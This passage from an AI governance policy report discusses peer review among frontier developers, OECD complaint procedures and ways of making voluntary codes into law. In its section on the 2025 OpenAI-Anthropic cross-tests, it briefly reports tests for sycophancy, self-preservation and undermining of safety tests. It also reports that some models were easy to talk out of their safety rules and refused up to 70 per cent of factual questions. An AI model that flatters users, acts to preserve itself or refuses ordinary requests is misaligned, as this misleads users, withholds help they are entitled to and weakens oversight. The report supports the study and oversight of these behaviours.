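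INPO depended on an accident at one company harming all the others. This is only partly true of AI developers. A disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them, much as an accident at one chemical company hurt others in Barnett and King's study. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes a small example from 2026. The US Commerce Department imposed export controls after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, which forced the company to disable the model. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government has since lifted both restrictions.

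However, AI developers also compete for the same customers, and most nuclear companies in the 1980s did not. The value to a company of making a rival safer is roughly

(fall in the chance of an accident) × (loss from the rival's accident − business gained from it)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviews cost each participant 5 and cut the chance of an accident at a rival by 2 percentage points. A nuclear operator would lose 500 from the accident and gain nothing, so the reviews are worth 0.02 × 500 = 10 to it, more than they cost, and it takes part. An AI developer would also lose 500 but would gain 400 in business from customers who left the rival. Its net loss would be 100, so it doesn't take part, because the reviews are worth only 0.02 × 100 = 2 to it.

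Developers would have more reason to inspect one another if an accident at one could be bad enough for governments to close the whole industry, or if they all had to help pay for the damage. A government could require such payments with a law like Price-Anderson, under which every frontier developer would contribute to compensation for a catastrophe at any of them. This would be unfair to careful companies if the reviews were weak.

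Timing would also have to change. A nuclear plant runs for decades, so reviewers who visit every two years can find most lasting problems. An AI developer may release several generations of models between two such visits, so reviews would need to cover each major model as well as the company's general procedures.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results that August. Each used its own tests, and both relaxed some external safeguards so that the testers could study the models' own behavior.

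Anthropic looked for several problems, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), willingness to help with misuse, attempts at self-preservation and the ability to undermine safety tests. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about as well as its own models, but was concerned that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could help people do harm. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following the right instructions when a developer's and a user's conflicted, but were easier than o3 and o4-mini to talk out of their safety rules. In one set of factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

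The exercise showed that competitors could find faults in each other's models and publish them. It also gave each company a check on its own tests, because a rival's tests might find faults that its own had missed. But it was an incomplete peer review. The companies had already released the models, so no launch depended on the results. They tested only the models, so nobody checked whether either company had followed its safety framework. They also chose the tests themselves and did not agree on a common scale.

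Two companies that review each other are tempted to trade lenient reviews. A larger group could avoid this by reviewing in a circle, so that A reviews B, B reviews C and C reviews A, with a new random order each year.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government testers compete less with one another and have no product to sell. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, describes their access as limited to a short period. The tests gave OpenAI and the two governments an independent view of the model, but the institutes had no power to delay its release.

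In November 2024, the US convened the first meeting of an international network of such institutes. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download, for general knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to invent facts. They found that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents.

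This is closer to a peer review of the testers than of the developers. If two institutes give the same model different scores, a developer can quote the better one. Agreement on methods would make that harder and let one country rely on another's tests without repeating them. But testing is easier when anyone can download the model. For most frontier models, the institutes need the developer's permission, and a developer that expects a bad result can refuse it.

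### An industry standards body

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), Bloomberg soon reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and which would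 put the new body under the SEC.

FINRA differs from a peer review because its full-time staff, not its members, carry out inspections. Membership is also compulsory, and FINRA's rules have the force of law. A voluntary body that copied only FINRA's name would lack the features that let it discipline brokers.

Thomas, who had argued for such a body in Lawfare that April, has set out the most detailed design. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and a new member would need majority support from both groups. Staff would examine training, testing and monitoring, including for models companies use only internally. A company could appeal against a decision to the board, then to the supervising government agency and finally to a court. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the agency could write one itself.

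Thomas expects members to support enforcement because each wants its rivals under scrutiny. That is plausible for a rule that burdens some developers more than others, but less so for one that would delay them all, since every member would then gain from weak enforcement. The design therefore needs the agency's power to step in, which a voluntary body would not have.

Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test models before release. Elon Musk called instead for developers to test one another's models, and wanted three or four leading Chinese companies to take part. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone couldn't change companies' behaviour. She thought companies must also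 have a duty to fix the problems testers find.

### Trade secrets, competition law and too few reviewers

Nuclear operators could show each other their control rooms without losing customers, but an AI developer that lets a rival's engineers study its unreleased model may reveal what the model can do and how the company trained it. Even the voluntary exercise of 2025 took place amid distrust. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken terms that forbid using Claude to build competing products.

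A review can separate the people who design the tests from those who run them. Rivals are good at thinking of weaknesses to test for, so they could design the tests and submit them to a neutral laboratory. The laboratory would run them on its own secure computers and tell the rivals only whether the model had passed. It would give the full results to the developer and, for the most dangerous abilities, to the government. INPO's experience suggests that criticism can be franker when it is private, but outsiders would still need to know which companies had refused a review or failed to fix a serious problem.

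**Competition law.** Competition authorities might object if developers agreed to delay products or if reviewers passed on rivals' release dates. Sharing test methods is probably much safer. Thomas proposes that Congress exempt safety coordination from antitrust law. Until then, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which allows some voluntary agreements between companies that might otherwise break antitrust law. A code can reduce the risk further if reviewers never see prices or launch plans and each developer decides for itself what to do about a bad result.

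**Reviewers.** Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and most of them work for developers or might want to. Thomas puts the annual pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million. For illustration, suppose that six developers each release four major models a year and that eight specialists spend 21 working days on each model. The reviews would take 24 × 8 × 21 = 4,032 days of work a year, or about 18 full-time people working 220 days each. Paying them would cost about $18 million, which the largest developers could easily afford. But releases come in clusters, and if four developers each launched a model in the same month, the body would need 32 specialists at once.

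FATF's current procedures deal with a similar shortage by requiring members to contribute a minimum number of assessors. An AI body could likewise require each developer to lend staff for a few months a year, though auditors working under the White House accord and state laws will be competing for the same people. Borrowed reviewers should not examine their own employer or a company that has just examined it, and should agree not to take a job with any company they review until a year or two after the review. Some tests, such as those of whether a model can help with biological weapons, may require a security clearance. Thomas points out that foreign nationals can't get one in the United States, so Musk's proposal for Chinese and American companies to test each other's models would have to leave out some of the most dangerous abilities. Each government could test its own companies' models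 for those abilities, using methods both sides had agreed on.

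## Handling complaints through National Contact Points

A complaints procedure lets people who may have been harmed by a company start an inquiry, whereas self-reporting and peer review give them no formal role. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises have had such a procedure since 2000, and in February 2026 the OECD published guidance that applies the Guidelines to AI.

Governments first adopted the Guidelines in 1976. The eleven chapters make recommendations to companies on subjects including human rights, employment, the environment, bribery and consumer interests. Companies do not sign the Guidelines and have no legal duty to follow them. But every adhering government must run a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints about companies, according to the OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), an annual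 report covering 2025. There are now 52 of these offices.

This arrangement avoids a weakness of the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima Code, which a developer can escape by declining to take part. A complaint can concern any multinational company that operates in or from an adhering country, even if the harm happened elsewhere. Complaints received in 2025 concerned events in 56 countries, 24 of which don't adhere to the Guidelines. A Chinese developer with operations in France could face a complaint there, even though China doesn't adhere.

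### The five stages of a complaint

The official name for a complaint is a specific instance. Any interested person or organisation, from any country, can submit one. It then goes through up to five stages:

1. **Coordination.** If the complaint involves more than one adhering country, their offices agree on which will lead.
2. **Initial assessment.** The lead office decides whether the issues deserve further examination.
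3. **Good offices.** If it accepts the complaint, the office helps the two sides to talk, usually through mediation. The company can refuse.
4. **Conclusion.** The office issues a final statement, which may include recommendations. Some offices also issue a determination, a public finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines.
5. **Follow-up.** The office checks whether the company has carried out the agreement or the recommendations.

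Each office writes its own detailed procedures. At the end of 2025, three of the 52 still had none.

### What happened to the complaints that closed in 2025

Offices received 120 new complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58, set in 2020. Individuals submitted 71 per cent of them, up from 23 per cent a year earlier, while the numbers from trade unions and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) changed little. The OECD thinks years of publicity may partly explain the rise. Offices also asked for help with AI-generated complaints, so AI may have contributed by making complaints easier to draft.

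Few of these 120 complaints have a result yet, because a case usually takes more than two years. The results for 2025 come from the 56 cases that offices closed that year, most of which were probably filed before these 120. The OECD gives some results only as percentages, which the table converts into whole numbers of cases.

| Result | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office closed the case | 56 | |
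| Office had accepted it | 30 | 54% of closed cases |
| Parties went to mediation | 12 | 40% of accepted cases |
| Mediation led to an agreement | 3 | 25% of mediated cases |
| Parties reached an agreement by any route | 7 | 23% of accepted cases |
| Parties reached no agreement | 23 | 77% of accepted cases |
| Office issued a determination | 7 | 30% of cases without agreement |

The OECD credits the offices with seven agreements, only three of which came from mediation. The other four presumably came from less formal talks, since offices can help the parties without mediating. The total is consistent with the other figures. The seven determinations made up 30 per cent of the cases without agreement, so about 23 of the 30 cases had no agreement and about seven did.

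Well-organised complainants usually pass the initial assessment. Among closed cases, offices had accepted 86 per cent of those from NGOs, 63 per cent of those from trade unions and 39 per cent of those from individuals. The OECD suggests that individuals may find it hard to build a viable case or may misunderstand what the offices can do.

Accepted complaints often stall because the company won't take part. This was the main obstacle in nine of the 23 cases that ended without agreement. In another seven, both sides took part but couldn't agree. The rest ended for other reasons, such as a complainant withdrawing or a dispute over the terms of the mediation.

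In 2023, 73 per cent of mediated cases ended in agreement, compared with 57 per cent in 2024 and 25 per cent in 2025. Over the same period, the share of failed cases in which the company had refused mediation fell from 64 to 39 per cent. The two trends may be related, because mediation is less likely to succeed if offices now persuade reluctant companies to attend. There were also so few mediated cases that two more agreements in 2025 would have raised the rate from 25 to 42 per cent.

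The cases that offices concluded in 2025 had lasted an average of 883 days, or about 29 months. That was six months less than the average in 2024, but still twice the OECD's guide of 12 to 14 months. Two cases had lasted more than five and a half years.

### Checking what companies did afterwards

National Contact Points made recommendations in 83 per cent of the cases they concluded, including nearly all of those that ended without an agreement. Recommendations have little value if nobody checks what the company does next. National Contact Points had planned to follow up 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024. In 2025, they reported following up their recommendations in six cases, fewer than the OECD would have expected.

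In two of the six cases, the office concluded that the company had carried out every recommendation. In two others, the company had carried out none. In the last two, the office reported what each side said and drew no conclusion. Even the two successes don't show what caused the change, because the companies may have had other reasons to act.

Follow-up by a National Contact Point can sometimes revive talks after mediation has failed. In 2019, three NGOs complained to the British office about Bonsucro, an organisation that certifies sugar producers. They said it had done too little about alleged human rights abuses in Cambodia by one of its members, a Thai sugar company. Mediation failed, and in 2022 the office found that Bonsucro had breached the Guidelines. The office contacted both sides again in September 2024. The two sides resumed talks on their own in January 2025 and later reached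 an agreement, about six years after the complaint.

### Uber and Shein

In April 2021, an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch office about Uber. No mediation took place because the two sides couldn't agree on its terms. In May 2025, the office found that Uber had failed to observe the Guidelines in three ways. It had not done enough to check whether drivers earned a living wage. Its practices for blocking drivers from the app fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and the chance to appeal, and the office saw particular risks in decisions made by algorithm. Uber had also failed to involve drivers properly in decisions that affected them.

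The office made recommendations, including on a living wage, and planned to follow up on them a year later. The OECD records no change in Uber's practices up to that point. The drivers had gained no money, but they had an official finding in their favour, which they could use in campaigns or negotiations.

The complaint against the fashion retailer Shein was quicker and may have had more effect. Two French members of parliament submitted it in June 2023 over working conditions, environmental damage, consumer protection and other issues. Shein took part in mediation, which failed. In September 2025, the French office found that Shein had not observed several parts of the Guidelines, which the company disputed. The office also noted that Shein had tried to formalise a sustainability policy since the complaint began. Many others also criticised Shein in those years, so the complaint was at most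 one reason for the policy.

The French case is a useful precedent for AI because Shein's headquarters are in a country that doesn't adhere to the Guidelines. Companies based in such countries were the subject of 9 per cent of the cases that offices closed in 2025, and of none in 2024. A French or German office could therefore examine a Chinese AI developer that operates in its country, even if the developer had never signed an AI code.

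### How often complainants obtain a remedy

OECD Watch, a network of more than 100 civil society groups that has followed the system for years, is much more critical of it. It titled its 2015 review of the first fifteen years of complaints *Remedy Remains Rare*. The network's coordinator, Joseph Wilde-Ramsing, says in SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system* that offices rejected far too many complaints, and that the vast majority of those they accepted neither ended the misconduct nor compensated the victims. For 2018, OECD Watch's *Report finds only two OECD Natl. Contact Point cases brought by NGOs* (2019) counted just two NGO complaints that resulted in a remedy.

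Access has since improved. According to OECD Watch's *State of Remedy 2024*, offices accepted the overwhelming majority of the community and NGO complaints they concluded that year. But they helped produce only three agreements, and the parties reached a fourth on their own. The main difficulty for an NGO is now getting a result after an office accepts its complaint.

The OECD and OECD Watch disagree mostly about what counts as success. The OECD treats recommendations and determinations as concrete outcomes, but a recommendation helps a worker who lost wages only if the company pays. The two organizations also count different cases, since OECD Watch leaves out complaints from individuals unless they are part of a community's case. Each has a reason to prefer its own account, as the OECD supports the network of offices and OECD Watch campaigns for binding laws. In *State of Remedy 2025* (2026),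 OECD Watch concludes that voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly, but it accepts that many complaints have contributed to remedies and changed business practices.

Both organisations report that cases take too long and that many offices have too few staff. These findings are probably sound, because the two organisations have such different aims.

### Why some offices get better results

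**Determinations.** A company risks little by refusing mediation if the office will end the case with general advice, but more if the office may publish a finding against it. In the compliance condition, such a determination raises *L*, the loss that follows a breach. Yet only seven offices issued any determinations in the cases they closed between 2023 and 2025, and OECD Watch complains that most offices give neither side a real incentive to take part. All seven determinations in 2025 went against the company, perhaps because offices drop weak complaints earlier. Companies may see this as bias, so an office that issues determinations should also publish the ones that clear a company.

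**Staff.** The offices together had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff in 2025, an average of 1.8 each. The largest had seven, and the smallest had a tenth of one person's time. A quarter of all staff were new to their roles that year. Germany's office received 9 per cent of all complaints between 2023 and 2025 with fewer than two full-time staff. Only 29 per cent of offices have more than two. They include the British, Dutch, French and Norwegian offices, whose determinations the OECD describes. Better-staffed offices can still be slow, and the Dutch one took four years to handle a complaint about Uber.

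**Independence.** In 20 countries, the office consists of officials from a single ministry. If that ministry also promotes exports or foreign investment, its officials may be reluctant to criticise an important company. Four governments have instead appointed outside experts, and 14 have combined officials with representatives of business, unions or civil society. Business has a place in 43 offices or their advisory boards, trade unions in 41 and civil society groups in 33.

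About 17 per cent of National Contact Points tell the officials who decide on export credits, trade missions and similar support which companies have been involved in complaints. This gives companies that rely on such support a reason to cooperate. The largest AI developers probably don't need export credits, but many want government contracts, so an office could send the same information to the officials who award them.

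A finding can affect a company's reputation only if people can read it. According to OECD Watch's *Public final statements*, 40 of 51 offices publish adequate final statements or have committed to doing so.

The offices also review one another, which became compulsory with the 2023 revision of the Guidelines. The first eight compulsory reviews began in 2025. Each office under review had reviewers from two others, and none of the 15 reviewing offices was under review in that round, which made it harder to trade favours. In 2025, eight offices reported on 68 recommendations they had received under the earlier voluntary system. They had fully carried out 53 per cent, partly carried out 37 per cent and ignored or failed to carry out the rest. They had most trouble with recommendations to hire more staff or change the office's structure, which are usually decisions for a minister who doesn't take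 part in the review.

### The OECD's guidance on AI

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* on 19 February 2026, as Petterson notes in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. Due diligence here means the work a company does to find, prevent and repair the harm it may cause. The OECD divides it into six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into the company's policies and management.
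2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce that harm.
4. Track whether the measures are in place and what they achieve.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help to provide one, where appropriate.

The guidance covers three overlapping groups of companies: those that supply inputs such as data, computing power and money; those that design, build and run AI systems; and those that use AI in their business. For the first two steps, the OECD suggests that companies set thresholds for the risk they will tolerate, keep an up-to-date register of their AI systems and prepare plans for accidents. It presents these as examples rather than a checklist.

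Even before 2026, companies could face complaints about AI, because the Guidelines ask them to carry out due diligence on the effects of science, technology and innovation. But what counted as adequate due diligence on an AI model was less clear. The OECD now says that National Contact Points can draw on the guidance when they decide on alleged violations, so a complainant can argue that a developer skipped a specific step in the guidance.

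The guidance also lists related provisions in other texts, including the EU's AI Act and the Hiroshima Code. The Hiroshima Code has no complaints office of its own, but this list could give it an indirect one. A National Contact Point deciding whether a developer assessed its risks properly could consult the Code's provisions on risk assessment. It would still have to base its finding on the Guidelines, and the OECD warns that the listed texts are not equivalent.

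Australia's National Contact Point called the OECD's guidance the most comprehensive available on managing AI risk in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026). OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups, criticises the guidance in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* for not setting out the wide range of harm AI can do to people, workers and the environment, and for neglecting repressive governments that may misuse AI. The OECD chose not to set a fixed list of risks so that the guidance would stay current. That is reasonable for a fast-moving technology, but it means a complainant must first persuade the National Contact Point that a particular risk was foreseeable.

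The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, called the guidance's omission of data labellers in countries such as the Philippines "a moral failure". Data labellers prepare the examples that developers use to train models, and some look at violent images all day for $1 to $3 an hour. The criticism is partly unfair, because the guidance lists data annotation companies among those it covers and acknowledges that such work has involved harmful labour practices. OECD Watch still advises campaigners to cite the guidance in complaints.

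### A complaint about a missing safety test

Among the recent cases the OECD describes, the closest to a complaint about AI is the one against Uber, which used algorithms to manage its workers. A complaint about frontier AI safety would be rather different.

Suppose an American developer with an office in London has promised to test every major model, before release, for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. In early 2027, it releases a model without running the test. A British campaign group hears about this from a former employee and submits a complaint on 1 March.

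The group could complain in London, because the developer operates there, but the British and American offices would have to agree on which should lead. In 2025, offices closed 15 cases in which the company had its headquarters in one adhering country and the problem arose in another. The office in the headquarters country led 67 per cent of them. The American office might therefore lead this one, particularly as the developer decided to release the model in the United States. The group should find out early whether the lead office issues determinations.

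The complaint would rely mainly on the general policies chapter, which contains the due diligence provisions. Complainants cited that chapter in 85 of the 120 new cases in 2025. The complaint could also cite the chapter on science, technology and innovation. If the developer had told the public or its customers that it had tested the model, the chapters on disclosure and consumer interests would also be relevant.

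The office judges conduct against the Guidelines, not the developer's own safety framework, so the broken promise would not itself be a breach. But the framework would be useful evidence, because it would show that the developer knew about the risk, considered it serious and had a test for it. The OECD also lists weapons of this kind as an example of a high-risk use. The developer might reply that it had run a different, equally good test but couldn't share the results for security reasons. Without the former employee's evidence, the group would struggle to answer.

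If the complaint fared like others that closed in 2025, it would have an 86 per cent chance of being accepted, the rate for complaints from NGOs. Seven of the 30 accepted cases ended in agreement, so the overall chance of an agreement would be about 20 per cent (0.86 × 7/30). The chance of a determination would also be about 20 per cent on average, but close to zero at an office that doesn't issue them. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from very few cases.

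*UK NCP* (2011, last updated in July 2025) sets out how the UK National Contact Point handles a complaint. The office first decides whether to accept the case, then offers mediation, and then examines the complaint itself if necessary. At the average pace of 2025, the case would end on 31 July 2029. The table assumes that the developer releases four major models a year at regular intervals.

| If the case lasts | Days | Further models released by then |
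|---|---|---|
| 14 months, the upper end of the OECD's guide | 426 | 4 |
| As long as the average case in 2025 | 883 | 9 |
| The same, plus a follow-up a year later | 1,248 | 13 |
| As long as the Uber case | 1,506 | 16 |

By July 2029, the developer might have withdrawn the model the complaint was about. The group should therefore ask for a lasting change in procedure, such as a rule that no model goes on sale until a named executive confirms in writing that the tests are complete. According to the OECD, offices and complainants already tend to seek policy changes at a company's headquarters.

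An AI code with its own complaints office could avoid much of the delay, because whether a developer ran a named test by a certain date is a far narrower question than whether Uber's drivers around the world earn a living wage. The code could require the developer to show the office its test record within 30 days, and the office to publish its answer within 60. Disputes over whether the test was good enough would still take longer.

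### Which AI harms suit this route

Complaints are most useful where people know they have been harmed, the company is likely to keep doing the same thing for years, and a change in its policy would help. Poor working conditions for data labellers meet all three criteria. So do automated systems that underpay or dismiss workers, or that wrongly refuse people jobs and loans. National Contact Points have long handled many complaints about employment and human rights, and the complainants can describe what happened to them without access to a developer's internal records.

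Complaints can also address lasting risks to privacy. In 2021, the research group SOMO complained to the Norwegian office about the telecommunications company Telenor, which was selling its business in Myanmar. SOMO acted on behalf of 474 civil society organisations there. The office concluded in December 2025 that Telenor had not done enough to assess the risks to human rights. It recommended that the company keep working on a scheme to support people in Myanmar whose digital records put them at risk. An AI company that sold or shut down a chatbot business could similarly expose its users' private conversations.

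The procedure is poorly suited to dangers that a developer must deal with before release. No office can order a company to delay a model, and a finding more than two years after an attack would come too late for the victims. Complaints are also unlikely to cover models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders may not know the models exist. Even after a disaster, it might be impossible to show which model the attackers had used.

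Current employees are often best placed to report a skipped test, but complaining can expose them. In September 2026, OECD Watch's *News & publications* reported that Indigenous representatives and others who had complained about the Norwegian energy company Statkraft were facing increased public exposure. An employee with evidence about a dangerous model would be safer using a confidential whistleblower channel, such as those governments promised in the Paris Call. The employee could also get an answer sooner if the official who received the report had the power to inspect the developer's records.

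## Turning a code into binding law

A National Contact Point can publish a finding against a company, but fining the company or ordering it to act requires a law. Lawyers call it "hardening" when a code's content becomes legally binding, and this can happen in four main ways.

| Route | What happens | Who enforces the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments put the code's rules into a treaty | Each party, through its own laws | Trade in hazardous chemicals |
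| National statutes | Legislatures copy some or all of the code | National regulators and courts | Marketing of baby formula |
| Proof of compliance | A statute sets a general duty, and the regulator accepts the code as a way to meet it | The regulator | The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI |
| Public promise | A company tells customers that it follows a code, and then breaks it | Consumer authorities and courts | False claims to follow a privacy code |

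Companies can already be held to their public promises under existing law. The US Federal Trade Commission has brought dozens of cases against companies that falsely claimed to take part in privacy schemes agreed between the United States and Europe. In California, the activist Marc Kasky sued Nike over its public statements about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2002, and Nike settled it the next year for $1.5 million.

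Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code that it has told them it follows. But the broken commitment must be "not aspirational but … firm and … capable of being verified", and the breach must be likely to affect what consumers buy. A promise to test every model before release could meet the first condition, but a promise to take appropriate steps could not. The rule also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it applies only to codes they have told consumers they follow.

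### Hazardous chemicals: from guidelines to a treaty

In the 1980s, companies in rich countries exported pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries with little capacity to test or control them. The FAO adopted a voluntary code on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adopted guidelines on the chemical trade in 1987. In 1989, the two organisations added a procedure called prior informed consent, which worked in four steps:

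1. A government that banned or severely restricted a chemical to protect health or the environment reported this to the FAO or UNEP.
2. The two organisations sent a summary of the risks to every participating country.
3. Each country decided whether to accept future imports of the chemical.
4. The organisations circulated the decisions, and exporting governments were supposed to make their companies respect them.

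An exporting government could ignore a refusal without breaking any law. At the 1992 Rio conference, governments set a target of making the procedure work everywhere by 2000, possibly through a binding agreement. They negotiated the treaty between March 1996 and March 1998 and signed it in Rotterdam that September. It took effect in 2004, after 50 countries had ratified it.

The negotiators could build on the voluntary procedure. Most governments had already named an office to handle the decisions, and the treaty started with a list of 27 chemicals from the voluntary scheme. Governments also ran the new procedure voluntarily while they waited for ratifications. But the voluntary stage may not have saved much negotiating time, because governments negotiated the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, in about two and a half years without a comparable scheme to copy.

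Making the procedure binding also made it harder to add chemicals to the list. Under the voluntary procedure, a ban by one government could be enough to include a chemical. The treaty requires notifications from two regions, a review by an expert committee and the agreement of all the parties. The committee has recommended listing chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer, but a small group of governments has blocked the listing since 2006. The parties did not create a committee to oversee compliance until 2019, when they put it to a vote because they could not reach consensus. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it.

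An AI treaty that copied this arrangement could let one government block a new safety test for years. A better design would put the duty to test in the treaty and let a technical body update the tests by majority vote.

### Baby formula: one country at a time

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states meet, adopted the International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes in May 1981 by 118 votes to 1, with the United States voting against. Campaigners had been boycotting Nestlé since 1977, arguing that its marketing persuaded mothers in poor countries to give up breastfeeding for formula, which they often had to mix with unsafe water. WHO could have proposed binding regulations, but a recommendation was much easier for governments to support.

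Under the code, governments should put its rules into effect, including through legislation. Many of these rules are easy to copy into a statute because they name a specific act. For example, companies should not advertise formula to the public, give free samples to mothers or offer health workers gifts to promote it.

By March 2024, 43 years after the code was adopted, 146 of WHO's 194 member states had put at least part of it into law, according to a joint count by WHO, UNICEF and the campaign network IBFAN. Only 33, about one in six, had laws substantially in line with the code, meaning that they included nearly all of its recommendations.

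Companies can get around partial laws. The United Kingdom bans advertising for newborn formula but allows it for follow-on formula, which is for babies over six months. A company can package the two products similarly, so that advertisements for follow-on formula also promote newborn formula. Governments can also repeal their rules, as China did in 2017.

A law may change little if nobody explains or enforces it. Aguayo, Ross and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring compliance with the International Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes in west Africa*, surveyed health facilities and shops in Burkina Faso, which had legislation, and Togo, which did not. They found violations in both countries, and nine in ten health workers had never heard of the code. Legislation had not ended the violations in Burkina Faso, though a survey of only two countries can't show how much difference it made.

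WHO and UNICEF found in 2022 that formula marketing was still common. Just over half of the roughly 8,500 parents and pregnant women they surveyed in eight countries reported seeing or hearing it. The share was 84 per cent in the United Kingdom, 92 per cent in Vietnam and 97 per cent in China. Much of the marketing was online, where a national regulator may struggle to act against a foreign company or a paid influencer.

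Nobody knows how much marketing there would have been without the code, so these figures don't show that it failed. They do suggest that writing a code into law country by country is slow and leaves many gaps that companies can use. AI developers can serve customers in one country from another, so they could use such gaps more easily than formula companies.

### Due diligence: a law that grew and then shrank

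In 2011, the OECD adopted due diligence from the new UN Guiding Principles in its own Guidelines and extended it from human rights to most of the other subjects the Guidelines cover. Two years later, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, many of them making clothes for Western brands. French campaigners and members of parliament used the disaster to press for a law.

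The French law of March 2017 covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Each company must publish and carry out a plan that identifies serious risks to people and the environment, including risks at its subsidiaries and regular suppliers. If a company doesn't, a campaign group or trade union can send it a formal notice and, after three months, ask a court to order it to comply. People who suffer harm can also sue for damages.

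Parliament had also approved fines of up to €10 million, but France's Constitutional Council struck them down before the law took effect. It held that the duties, which referred broadly to human rights and fundamental freedoms, were too imprecise to justify a punishment. Such broad wording had helped the UN and OECD texts win wide support.

Courts could still order companies to improve their plans. In December 2023, a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to do so, partly because its map of risks was too general to guide action. An appeal court upheld the decision in 2025. Both rulings concern the quality of the plan, and it is harder to tell whether workers at La Poste's subcontractors are better off.

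In 2024, the EU adopted a similar directive, which requires member states to pass national laws. Within a year, the European Commission proposed weakening it to reduce costs for business. Industry groups and the governments of the United States and Qatar also pressed for changes. The EU adopted the amendments in February 2026.

| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover |
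| First companies must comply | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Limit on fines | At least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| EU-wide rules on civil liability | Included | Removed |
| Duty to adopt a climate plan | Included | Removed |

Member states now have until July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and the French law still applies. The process of turning a code into binding law can be reversed, especially between a law's adoption and its application. During that period, companies have not yet paid to comply, so they still have a strong reason to lobby against the law, and nobody can yet point to its benefits.

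The directive will also do little about the misuse of AI models. Its duties cover a company's suppliers and the distribution of its products, but not how customers use them. The OECD's voluntary guidance on AI is broader, so a developer could comply with the directive and still fall well short of the guidance.

### Frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

Safety frameworks hardened much faster. California made them compulsory for the largest developers in September 2025, two years after Anthropic published the first one.

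California's legislature first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required outside audits and set up a state board for frontier models. A first offence could have cost a developer up to 10 per cent of what it spent on computing power to train the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest models and applied strict rules even to their basic uses. He then asked a group of experts to propose another approach.

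The result was the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025). Its opening findings describe frameworks as an industry best practice that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted, but add that some developers' reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The legislature made an existing practice binding because voluntary adoption had been uneven.

SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that describes its thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors and handling of risks from models it uses only internally. These topics closely resemble those in the Seoul commitments.

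Most importantly, the law adds a requirement that a large developer comply with its own framework. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it acted reasonably and in good faith. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

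But the developer still chooses its thresholds. The bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose, according to *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. To meet opponents' concerns, lawmakers also dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made summaries of internal-use risks confidential.

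SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and it did not forbid that kind of change. It may also encourage developers to make vague promises, because they can be fined for breaking a precise promise but not for declining to make one.

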